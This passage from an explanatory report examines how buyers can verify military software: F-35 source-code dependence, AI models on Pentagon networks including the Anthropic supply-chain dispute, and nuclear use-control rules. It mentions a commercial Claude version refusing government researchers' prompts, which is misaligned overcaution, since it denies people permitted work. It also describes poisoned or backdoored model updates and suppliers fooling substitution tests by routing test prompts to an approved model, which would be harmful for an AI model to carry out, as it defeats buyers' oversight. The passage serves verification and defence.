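Proof of a remote off switch would be the code or circuit that disables the jet on command, a recording of such a command, or an aircraft that had shut down because of one. Nobody has made such evidence public. The claim is also doubtful because Russia or China would try hard to find the switch, which could expose American jets too if they share the design. But buyers can't rule out a switch by themselves, because that would require examining all the code and chips on the aircraft.

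A supplier could also disable a weapon without sending a command. If the weapon needed a signed authorisation that expired, like the one described earlier for a ground vehicle, the supplier could stop renewing it. No public evidence suggests that the F-35 needs such an authorisation to fly.

### Dependence on data, updates and parts

The evidence for dependence is much stronger. Without new mission data, the jet gradually loses its ability to recognise and avoid an enemy's newest radars. Many of its electronic boxes are sealed for export control, so users must return them to designated facilities for repair. The United States removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 over its purchase of Russian air-defence missiles, and withheld aircraft that Turkey had already paid for. The Dutch government acknowledged that an American block on spare parts would affect its ability to use its weapons.

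It is unclear how long a cut-off fleet would stay useful. American testers disconnected parts of ALIS in August 2023 and again in mid-2024 to see how this affected flight operations, but DOT&E was still analysing the data when it reported on the tests. Even the United States, which has the best access to parts, had only one in four of its F-35s fully mission capable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*, an account of a congressional audit published in June 2026.

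In a post quoted by TWZ, Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence think tank, said the dependence was real but argued that it would not be the main problem for an air force that also relied on American satellites, targeting and munitions. His argument is fair for wartime planning, but it doesn't help a buyer find out what software its jets are running today.

### The "jailbreak" remark

In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, was asked on a podcast about losing American support. He said, "You can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone," according to a machine translation in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* (Trevithick, 2026). Jailbreaking means removing a manufacturer's restrictions so that a device will run other software. Tuinman gave no technical detail and may have been speaking hypothetically.

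His successor, Derk Boswijk, told parliament on 17 March that the remark concerned a very unlikely and undesirable situation, and that Tuinman had not advocated breaking the F-35 agreements (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Boon en Wilders* (2026)). Another member had asked whether a jailbreak was technically possible and whether the contracts allowed it. In *Beantwoording schriftelijke vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen*, Boswijk (2026) repeated this explanation and answered neither question.

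A jailbreak would need either the signing key or a flaw in the start-up check, like the one researchers found in NVIDIA's Tegra X1 chip. If Dutch engineers used such a flaw to disable the signature check and load Dutch software, the jet would also accept an enemy's software until they installed a new check with a Dutch public key. They would also have to write and test their changes without the original development tools, and they would still need a source of spare parts.

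### What a signature gives a buyer

The supplier's signature shows that the supplier released the software, not that the buyer's own authority approved its contents. A buyer that could extract hashes from its aircraft could also check whether they all run the same software. If 39 of its 40 jets had the same hash, the other might have missed an update, or somebody might have altered its software. But if the supplier had sent all 40 a special version, the hashes would all match. Comparing hashes with another buyer could expose this, provided that the two fleets should be running the same release. Often they should not, because jets with the newer TR-3 computers run a different series of software from older ones, and mission data differs between countries by design.

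| What the buyer has | What it can establish | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's public key | The supplier released this file | Whether anyone outside the supplier reviewed it |
| Hashes from its own jets | Which jets match one another | Whether the whole fleet has the wrong version |
| Hashes from other buyers | Whether it received a special version | What the common version does |
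| Source code | What the code is meant to do | Whether the installed file came from that code |
| Source code and build tools | That the reviewed code produces the installed file | Whether reviewers missed something |

The last two rows matter most in the F-35 dispute. Britain asked for source code, but without the exact compiler and settings, it could not have confirmed that the code matched the software on its aircraft. A buyer of the drone would need the weights' training record for the same reason.

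All these comparisons also depend on protected hardware to measure the files accurately, and on an F-35 the supplier provides that hardware too.

In February 2020, Lockheed Martin announced a plan with the security company Guardtime Federal to check software from outside suppliers through to delivered aircraft (Lockheed Martin, 2020). There appear to be no published results. Such a system could catch tampering between the factory and the flight line, but it would help a buyer that distrusts the supplier only if the buyer could run the check independently.

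### Why suppliers refuse

The strongest objection to giving F-35 buyers copies of the code is secrecy. The electronic-warfare code shows how the jet detects radars and feeds them false information. An enemy that obtained it could design radars to defeat every F-35, so each country with a copy adds to the risk for all the others.

Suppliers also want the fleets to stay compatible. Jets from different countries exchange data in flight, and if each buyer could stay up to three releases behind, four versions would be in service at once. Testers would then have to check six mixed pairings instead of none.

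A local change may also invalidate the software's safety certification, which covers a particular version. Lockheed Martin has all the code and tools, yet its own updates have accidentally introduced faults. In the 2025 fiscal year, testers filed 17 deficiency reports on one F-35 software version, 30R08, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions (DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*). A small national team could probably break working functions too.

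These objections apply mainly to changing or copying the software. They are much weaker against letting a buyer confirm which version it has, because checking a hash reveals no electronic-warfare methods and changes nothing on the aircraft.

In its 2025 answers, the Dutch government added a buyer's objections to licensing the source code. It said a licence would be expensive because companies want to recover their investment, but did not estimate the cost. It also said that American law restricts access to the technology and that the Dutch forces often lack the skills to maintain such software.

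### Remedies and their costs

There is no public record of an F-35 buyer using escrow or its own countersignature, so what follows is a judgement about how either might work.

In source-code escrow, a third party holds the code and gives it to the buyer if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier going bankrupt or refusing support. The deposit has to include the build tools and some way to get the rebuilt software signed, because the jet will reject unsigned software. Someone also has to update the deposit with every release. Escrow gives buyers little protection in a political break with the United States, because an American agent would have to obey an order to withhold the code, and a foreign agent would need American permission to receive it.

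In the meantime, the agent could build each release from the deposited code and send every buyer the resulting hash. Buyers could then check, without seeing the code, that their installed software was built from it, though they would have to trust whoever reviewed the code.

Under supervised inspection, the buyer's engineers read the code in the supplier's secure room and take no copies. They would also need to watch the build and keep a hash of the result, because the supplier could otherwise show them one program and ship another. At 200 lines an hour, reading 8 million lines would take 40,000 hours, or about 25 years of work for one person. A later release that changed 5% of the code would take 2,000 hours. Buyers could share the work, but a tired reader can easily miss a well-hidden backdoor.

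In a joint build, the supplier and buyer would compile the same code on separate machines and compare hashes. Similar independent rebuilds would have exposed the SolarWinds attack. This method gives the strongest link between code and aircraft, but requires the most disclosure. The shared laboratories suggest what the facilities might cost. Lockheed Martin won a contract worth up to $213.3 million for the British, Australian and Canadian laboratory, according to Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin to add new F-35 Mission Data Load production line*. The contract covered engineering and support for mission data only.

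With a buyer countersignature, the jet would install a release only if both the supplier and the buyer's authority had signed it. The buyer could test the release, compare its hash with other buyers' and then sign, without needing source code. The American services have already shown that a customer can refuse software. They refused new jets for a year because the software did not work properly on the TR-3 computers, and began accepting them in July 2024 with a cut-down version of the software.

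The delay from a national review might be tolerable. By late 2025, release 30R08 had spent more than 45 months in flight testing, so a 30-day review would have added about 2% to that time. Mission data is more urgent, because a new enemy radar may require a new file within days. Britain's staff at Eglin could perhaps sign British files as soon as they finished testing them.

A countersignature has two serious weaknesses. A buyer that can't test independently would largely be trusting the supplier when it signs, and the ban on tests outside the continental United States would limit independent testing by most F-35 buyers. The supplier also makes the hardware that checks the second signature, and could build in a way to bypass the check. Still, a countersignature would stop the supplier's ordinary update process from changing the jet without the buyer's knowledge. It seems the best first request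 for a buyer with little bargaining power, since it exposes no source code and leaves the common version intact. The buyer would have to negotiate it before production, because the factory installs the first public keys during production.

A national alternative to the F-35 gives a buyer the most control, at by far the highest price. Bronk estimated that creating a credible British force without the F-35 would take a decade and "vast investment". The Swiss defence ministry considers complete independence from foreign manufacturers unrealistic and unaffordable. Britain, Italy and Japan are sharing the cost of a new stealth fighter, known in Britain as Tempest. They will probably depend less on Washington for its software, but each could depend on the other two unless they agree early about who holds the source code and the signing keys.

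## Commercial AI models on military networks

The Pentagon has limited access to the language models it buys, much as its allies have limited access to the F-35 software that the Pentagon manages. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models, treat the weights as trade secrets and release new versions several times a year. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that eight technology companies agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. What the Pentagon can check about such a model depends mainly on whose computers hold the weights.

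### Who holds the weights

A supplier can deliver a model's files for installation on a closed military network, where the administrators can hash the weights as they would a drone's. They also control the prompts and the filter programs that block certain requests or answers. The supplier can't change anything unless someone brings in new files. If the supplier encrypts the weights to prevent copying, the administrators can still hash the encrypted file and notice if anyone replaces it.

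In a government cloud, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs the model in data centres reserved for official work. The company can hash the weights, but military users normally have only an account and no access to the weights file. They therefore depend on the company to report the hash, preferably with an attestation from protected hardware.

A supplier can also run the model on its own computers and sell access to it as a service. The user sends a prompt and gets back an answer, usually with a version name. The name is weak evidence of what is running, because the supplier can change the weights, hidden instructions or filters at any time without changing the name.

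| Arrangement | Who can read the weights' hash | Who can change prompts and filters | Who can change the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed military network | The network's administrators | The administrators and their contractors | The administrators, using files from the supplier |
| Government cloud | The cloud company | The cloud company and whoever built the application | The cloud company, ideally with government approval |
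| Service | The supplier | The supplier, though users write their own prompts | The supplier |

Users often reach the model through another company's software. The military has used Anthropic's model, Claude, mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Such software can add instructions to each prompt or choose which of several models will answer. An analyst could therefore get different answers from one day to the next even if no model's weights had changed. The manifest should include those instructions and the rules for choosing a model.

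### Could Anthropic alter a model in use?

The U.S. Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a special version of Anthropic's Claude, since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred the department from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from its systems. Anthropic sued in two courts.

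Much of the litigation concerns contracts and free speech, but it also raised the technical question of whether Anthropic can alter or disable Claude once the military is using it.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memorandum on 2 March that Anthropic might try to disable the model or change its behaviour during military operations. He also warned that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. On 17 March he told the district court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

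Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied in a sworn declaration that deployed models can't change on their own and that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut them down. To change Claude, the company has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it for use. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The limits on surveillance and weapons exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them. In April the company told the appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model, according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

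The government then changed its argument. In his second declaration, on 24 March, Michael discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that the threat was that Anthropic could secretly poison a new version, and that real-time access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern". They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

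Hash checks could help settle the original claim but not the later one, because a poisoned new version would arrive with a valid signature, and officials would add its hash to the manifest if it passed its tests. No known test can show that a model is free of backdoors, so the government's concern about updates is technically sound, but it applies equally to the next model from OpenAI or Google. The government's remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was distrust of the company, and inspecting a model file can't show whether that distrust is fair.

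### Evidence that could settle the question

The district court accepted Ramasamy's account because the government didn't rebut it. That is weaker than an independent inspection, since he works for a company with a great deal of money at stake. The department and its cloud providers could test his account with:

- the hash of Claude Gov's weights on the day of approval and on later dates
- a list of every account that can change the weights, prompts or filters, and a log of its use
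- records of network traffic between the servers and Anthropic
- a review of the runtime code, which could contain an expiry date that stops the model without any outside command

An outside laboratory could also set up a copy of the system and ask Anthropic's engineers to try to alter it using only their normal access. Their failure would not rule out a secret route, but it would be much better evidence than either side's declarations. None of this evidence appears to be public, and the cloud provider's logs may be classified.

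No similar inspection could rule out a poisoned update. A full training record would help, but nobody outside the company is likely to repeat the training run for a model of this size. The department can reduce the risk by keeping the old version in service while it tests both versions on the same military tasks and investigates where their answers differ. If Ramasamy is right that a new model must completely replace the old one, the department can also refuse an update it doesn't trust.

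### Opposite rulings

On 27 August the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The court found no reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage, and held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's designation under a different law, by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an article critical of the ruling, the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also decided that this law did not require malice. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the ruling's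 focus on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

The appeals court also cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The evidence appears to concern a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the district court, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The incident is good evidence that a refusal can disrupt official work, but it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic can alter Claude Gov, which is a different version.

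On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree. No decision seems to have been made public by early December, so the appeals ruling stands for now. There is no public evidence that Anthropic ever altered a model the military was already using.

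The ruling may also create a verification problem for other companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that some government contractors may have to report where they use Anthropic's products, including indirectly. A contractor that keeps manifests could search them for Claude's files, but one that buys a service from another company may be unable to tell which model the service uses.

### OpenAI's cloud-only terms

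OpenAI announced its own deal with the department hours after Hegseth's statement about Anthropic. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that the published terms limit OpenAI's models to the cloud and keep them off "edge devices" such as drones. OpenAI says "running and updating classifiers" will help it enforce limits on how the military uses its models. Classifiers sort requests or answers into types so that the system can block or flag some of them.

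The terms suggest that OpenAI will control part of the configuration after officials have approved the system. If OpenAI updates a classifier, the model could refuse a request it accepted the day before, even though the weights' hash is unchanged. If both companies' accounts are accurate, OpenAI has more technical control over its deployed system than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The full contract isn't public, however, and may let the department approve each classifier update.

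With cloud-only deployment, inspectors can examine one group of servers instead of thousands of drones, and an enemy can't capture the weights on a battlefield. But whoever runs the servers can cut off access, and a bad update can reach every user at once.

The terms may also be less effective than they seem at keeping OpenAI's models out of autonomous attacks. Transformer cites reporting in The Atlantic and The Verge that a cloud model could do most of the work leading up to an attack while a smaller model on the drone makes the final decision. A source quoted by The Verge also said that a classifier couldn't confirm whether a person had reviewed an attack.

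### Identifying a model from its answers

A user who can't read a model's hash can compare its answers with those of the approved version. Testers have to compare many answers because language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model may answer the same question differently each time.

Suppose the approved model answers "yes" to a certain question 60% of the time and a substitute does so 50% of the time. A tester needs about 210 answers to have a 90% chance of catching the substitute, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the substitute says "yes" 59% of the time, the tester needs about 20,600 answers, because the number needed rises with the inverse square of the difference between the two rates.

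In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin published a test that compares whole passages of text. It collects one set of answers from the approved weights and another from the service. It scores the similarity of any two answers, k, by counting the positions where their characters match, and then calculates

D = (average k within the approved set) + (average k within the service's set) − 2 × (average k between the sets).

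For one-word answers, k can be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the approved model calls a vehicle a "tank" 80% of the time and a "lorry" 20%, while the service's figures are 60% and 40%, then

D = 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

Two identical models would give a D of about zero. The test checks whether a larger value could be due to chance by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two sets and counting how often D is at least as large.

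With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of altered models. Of 31 commercial services tested that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Those companies had not necessarily swapped the model, since rounding the weights or using different software can also change the answers.

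LLMmap, another test from 2024, can tell 42 known model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy from as few as 8 prompts, but it isn't designed to catch a small change to one of them. DiFR, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, requires a trusted copy of the weights and the random seed behind each answer, so that the verifier can repeat the calculation and compare the results token by token. Within 300 tokens, it distinguished a model almost perfectly from a copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Newer tests may do better.

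The department would rarely have a supplier's weights to use as a reference, but it could save several thousand answers from the version it approved and compare later answers with them. It would have to choose the false-alarm rate carefully, because a daily test at 5% would produce about 18 false alarms a year. The test prompts would also have to look like ordinary work, or a dishonest supplier could send them to the approved model and everything else to a cheaper one.

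Prompt tests are much less likely to catch a hidden behaviour than a swapped model. If a backdoor responds to one prompt in a million, 10,000 random prompts have only about a 1% chance of triggering it. The tests are useful for noticing an unannounced change of version, but they are a poor substitute for checking a hash of the model's weights.

### New models within 30 days

Hegseth set out the department's AI strategy in a memorandum on 9 January (Department of War (2026)). It calls for arrangements with suppliers that let the military deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The ability to meet this target is to be a "primary procurement criterion" for future models.

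The memorandum argues that military AI is a race, so the side that learns and updates fastest will win. Commercial models are improving quickly, and troops with models that are months or years old will be at a disadvantage. Giving operators new models also produces feedback within days, which lets the military push out changes faster than an enemy can adapt. The argument is fairly strong for office work, where a person can correct a bad summary. It is weaker for planning attacks, where a new version's mistakes may be harder to spot and do more harm.

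The strategy sets no minimum amount of testing for each version. It lists testing, certification and authorisations to operate (the security approvals that software needs to run on a military network) among the "blockers" to eliminate. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute.

*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy officer, reports that those authorisations alone routinely take three to six months or longer in all three services. The Army may also need a separate assessment for each place it uses a model, from office servers to equipment in the field. If a supplier releases a new version every three months, a six-month process would approve a model that was already two versions old. Slow approvals are a real problem for the department, but skipping tests is not the only way to speed them up.

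Testing a model properly for a single use might be possible within 30 days. As with the drone's pictures, showing an error rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers without a serious error. At five minutes an answer, specialists would need 250 hours to check them, or about a week for seven people. But a general-purpose model may have 50 military uses that each need their own test. Testing all 50 would take 12,500 hours, or nearly 80 people working full-time for four weeks, and the next model might arrive before they finished.

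A sensible compromise would be to release a new version quickly for low-risk work and keep the older, tested version for everything else. Courtney proposes a similar scheme with tiered certification. He also recommends a standard "AI Bill of Materials", which could be the start of a manifest if it included hashes. A new model inside an autonomous weapon would still have to meet the directive's rules on modified weapons.

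### The Army's command-and-control prototype

The Army hired the weapons company Anduril, with Palantir and others, for a fast-moving project to prototype Next Generation Command and Control, a system that lets commanders share data and direct units. In October 2025 Reuters reported on an internal memorandum from the month before, in which the Army's chief technology officer called the prototype "very high risk". The memorandum reportedly said that the Army couldn't control what each user saw, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws still awaiting assessment.

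The Army's chief information officer replied that the memorandum was part of a process for finding and fixing such weaknesses. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. These replies are plausible, because early prototypes often have flaws and security reviews are meant to find them, but no public test report confirms that the weaknesses were fixed.

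The memorandum concerned the whole system rather than a particular AI model. An intruder in such a system could alter a model's prompts or answers without changing its weights, so a matching hash would give a commander little assurance that the answers were reliable. The missing record of user activity would also make it harder to find out who had changed a setting.

### Reporting duties in Congress

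The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, gives the department several duties that bear on commercial models. Courtney describes the main ones:

- Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, covering threats that include model tampering and supply-chain attacks.
- Section 1513 requires a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI, which would extend the rules that defence contractors already follow.
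- Section 1533 requires a team to develop common standards and test procedures for assessing models.

The policy was due in mid-June 2026. Courtney mentions no requirement in the act to compare a deployed model's hash with that of the version that testers examined. The department could add such a requirement through the policy or the security framework.

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to companies that have AI deals with the department worth $100 million or more and meet some other conditions. Vincent writes that these companies would have to disclose their security measures, who has access to the model weights, and any suspected sabotage or unauthorised access. They would also have to report cases in which a model had evaded safeguards or acted on its own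 in worrying ways.

The bill would require companies to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours. They would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days of establishing that the problem was material. They would also have to certify at least once every 90 days that the information they had given was still accurate and complete.

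These reports could warn the department about a stolen model or a hostile employee, which no hash on a military server would reveal. But they would come from the supplier, so a company that wanted to hide a change could leave it out, at some legal risk. The duties Vincent lists also don't require suppliers to report every routine change to a model, prompt or filter. A supplier that updated its model each month could release three versions between certifications. The department would learn more if the bill also required suppliers to provide the hash of each version and allowed government inspectors to compare it with the files on the servers.

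## Nuclear weapons safety rules and use-control codes as a precedent

The 2026 defence authorisation act does not seem to require the Pentagon to compare a deployed AI model with the version its testers examined. The US Air Force already requires this for software that can affect the firing of a nuclear weapon, through a certification that keeps the software to an approved version. The certification works alongside use control, the codes and devices that prevent anyone from using a weapon without authorisation. The Department of Energy, which builds the warheads, uses "surety" to mean safety, security and use control together in its order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026).

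Use control and certification prevent different failures. A launch code would stop a thief who didn't have it from launching a drone, but an authorised crew could still launch one with altered weights. Certification could catch the altered weights, but it wouldn't stop a thief from launching a drone whose files all matched the approved versions.

### The origin of permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The United States developed these locks in the early 1960s, mainly because it kept weapons at allied bases. Around 1960, an American inspection team found aircraft in Germany and Turkey loaded with American bombs and ready to take off, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. At the German airfield, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. He said he would shoot the pilot if the plane tried to leave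 without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands. His order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (The White House, 1962), covered weapons assigned to both American and allied forces.

The United States was slow to install permissive action links (PALs). The Department of Defense memorandum *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on a link for the Air Force's new long-range missile until a feasibility study was ready. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the defense secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no PAL. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks.

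### How a code enables a weapon

Higher command keeps the code and sends it with the order to use the weapon. The crew enters the code through a portable device or, on some aircraft, from the cockpit. If the code is correct, the PAL unlocks the weapon so the crew can arm it. Newer PALs accept several codes, so one message can unlock a particular group of weapons. Other codes are for training or for disabling the weapon.

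Early electronic permissive action links (PALs) used four-digit codes. A thief who tried one code every 10 seconds could get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours. The latest known type uses 12 digits, which would take more than 300,000 years at that rate. Later PALs also limit the number of tries, and a weapon disabled by too many wrong codes has to go back to the factory. The actual limits are secret, but if a six-digit PAL allowed ten wrong codes before disabling the weapon, a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing correctly.

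Designers expected a capable thief to try to bypass the lock, so they buried it deep inside the weapon and added anti-tamper measures that ruin the weapon if someone interferes. According to one account published in the 1980s, which outsiders cannot test, even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory could not set off such a weapon without the code.

Exactly what the code does inside the weapon isn't public. One theory is that it decrypts data the weapon needs to detonate, which would make bypassing the lock useless. A drone programme could do something similar by encrypting the model weights and sending the key with the launch order. As with sealed weights, an enemy could still install a different model.

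### Strong links, weak links and the unique signal

A PAL is meant to prevent unauthorized use, but a nuclear weapon also must not detonate in a fire, crash or lightning strike. In 1961 a B-52 bomber crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the accident defeated all but one of the safety mechanisms on one of its two bombs.

Later American weapons keep the parts essential to detonation inside a sealed region that blocks stray electricity. Power can enter only through two devices called strong links. One closes when it receives a particular signal that an operator initiates. The other closes only after the weapon has undergone the motions of a real flight, such as a missile's acceleration followed by free fall.

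Designers estimate that each strong link has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an accident. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than 1 in a million, which meets the American safety requirement for accidents. The risk is higher if a single event, such as a very hot fire, can defeat both links, as it is with signing keys that share a weakness.

Weak links guard against that kind of event. They are components that the weapon cannot detonate without and that are designed to fail early. For example, a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature will disable the weapon before a fire can destroy the strong links.

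The signal that closes the operator's strong link, called the unique signal, is a pattern very unlikely to arise by accident. Modern versions have 24 bits, so a random pattern has a 1 in 16.8 million chance of matching, and one wrong bit locks the device. The pattern is usually unclassified because it is meant to prevent accidents, not to keep out thieves.

The Air Force does not let a weapon's software store the unique signal in a directly usable form. The software can assemble the signal only after an operator acts, and must overwrite it after sending it. A drone's weapons lock could work the same way. A computer that crashed or ran the wrong program would then be very unlikely to produce the firing pattern by chance, although malicious software could still copy the pattern when the crew used it.

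### The dispute over Minuteman's launch codes

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, said the code to unlock the missiles had been eight zeros until 1977. After the media repeated his account, the House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether it was true. The military replied that it had never used eight zeros as a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). According to the blog Commonplace Facts (2020), the reply also described a process in which launch codes are not stored in the control centres.

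In a rebuttal, Blair (2015) quotes the Air Force's own manuals. The June 1973 manual describes a panel with eight code dials, which "under normal conditions" were to be set at 00000000. The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch on the panel, but none for entering a code. The Air Force then installed new panels that needed a code from outside the launch centre, and the March 1978 manual added a step for entering it.

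Blair also quotes an official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. The command wanted to let one member of each two-person crew sleep on duty. To prevent the other from launching alone, it decided to remove "the launch enable code" from the launch centres and send it with the launch order.

These documents strongly support Blair's main point, that before 1977 the crews had what they needed to unlock their missiles. They are less clear about whether eight zeros was the actual code. The 1973 manual mentions a "secure code" that the panel supplied when the crew turned the switch, so the panel may have held a different code while its dials were set to zero. The military's denial could then be literally true, but the missiles would have been no safer from a rogue crew.

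A code kept beside a weapon gives little protection against its operators. A drone's launch code would also give little protection against them if the crew wrote it on the case or the supplier gave every drone the same default. Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the Minuteman codes, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

Britain has relied more on people and procedures. In 2007 the BBC reported that the Royal Air Force had armed its last nuclear bombs, retired in 1998, with a key like one for a bicycle lock. The crew of a British missile submarine can launch without a code from London, although several people have to take part. Each submarine carries a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. If launching required a code from London, such an attack could prevent the submarines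 from launching. The United States also left its missile submarines without coded locks for decades before adding a use-control system.

### The Air Force's rules for weapon software

The Pentagon's four standards for nuclear weapons had hardly changed since 1960, according to an official quoted in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*. In December 2024 the department extended the fourth standard to cover unauthorised actions "by physical or digital means". Its *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also requires software to be formally certified before nuclear operations. The changed standards take effect only after the department and the services rewrite their detailed rules.

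The most detailed public rules are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), usually called manual 91-119. Segura reported in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 experts had met to rewrite the manual, and that the Air Force expected to publish the new edition in 2025. As of July 2026, the posted edition was still the one amended in August 2022.

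The manual focuses on "critical signals", which are messages or actions that help ready a nuclear weapon or make it safe again. It defines software to include configuration and data files that affect how the weapon operates, so a recognition model's weights would probably count. The Pentagon's 2026 software instruction, by contrast, doesn't mention weights.

The manual's rules follow the software from its approved copy into the weapon's memory:

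| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Delivery | Developers must protect critical software in transit with encryption, signatures or similar methods |
| Fielding | The programme may field only certified configurations, and checks should prove that the operational version is identical |
| Start-up | The weapon must use methods such as a root of trust and secure boot so that only trusted programs run |
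| Loading | Software may run only after the system has loaded and verified all program instructions, programming files and initialisation files |
| Result | The system must assume that loading has failed until it receives confirmation, and must report the result to the crew |
| Unused memory | Permanent memory must contain only code, data or a filler pattern that the system handles safely |
| Operation | If the software detects an unauthorised change to its code, it must return to a safe state and stop critical signals |

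The manual suggests comparing the fielded version with the certified one bit for bit as one way to show that they match. This method doesn't depend on a hash function.

The rule on unused memory covers space that a list of approved files can miss. If a chip has 1 MB of permanent memory and the approved program fills 700 KB, the remaining 300 KB has to hold a known pattern. If a fault sends the processor there, the system detects the pattern and responds safely. An inspector can also hash the whole megabyte, so an intruder can't hide a program in the unused part without changing the hash.

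The rule on changes during operation covers only executable code. A drone could comply with the rule and still fail to detect a change to its weights in memory, because the weights are data that the code reads. Nuclear systems must also use error-correcting memory, but that wouldn't stop software from overwriting the weights.

### Independent cross-check analysis

The Air Force can require a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis for the most critical software. A separate team looks for mistakes and deliberate sabotage. The team must show that the system performs authorised functions when it receives authorisation, "and nothing else".

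The Air Force requires this team to be independent of the developers. The team can't belong to the same company or government organisation as the developers. It obtains its own copies of the development tools from their original suppliers and writes its own procedures for finding sabotage. It can't tell the developers how it tests, and its fault reports shouldn't reveal which test found a problem. It reports suspected sabotage directly to the Air Force Safety Center. A former team member can't join the developers on the same programme for at least three years.

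The developers must also buy their compilers in a way that hides their intended use. This makes it harder for an enemy to give a nuclear programme a compiler that secretly adds malicious code. The checking team should finish by compiling the source code independently and comparing the result with the delivered software bit for bit. This comparison is only recommended, but fielding only certified configurations is mandatory.

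Other rules involve a second government department, the Department of Energy. Its *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (2026) requires the agency that builds the warheads to supply a voting member of the military group that reviews nuclear weapon safety. Its *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) lists preventing the "subversion of weapon functionality" among the aims of its surety standards. Altered model weights pose a similar problem, because a subverted weapon might reach authorised users and then fail to work as intended.

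These documents set out what people should do, but they aren't evidence that everyone complies. Blair cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013, ranging from mechanical failures to deliberate breaches of safety rules. His summary doesn't show how often a weapon had the wrong software, if it ever did.

### Certification after a change

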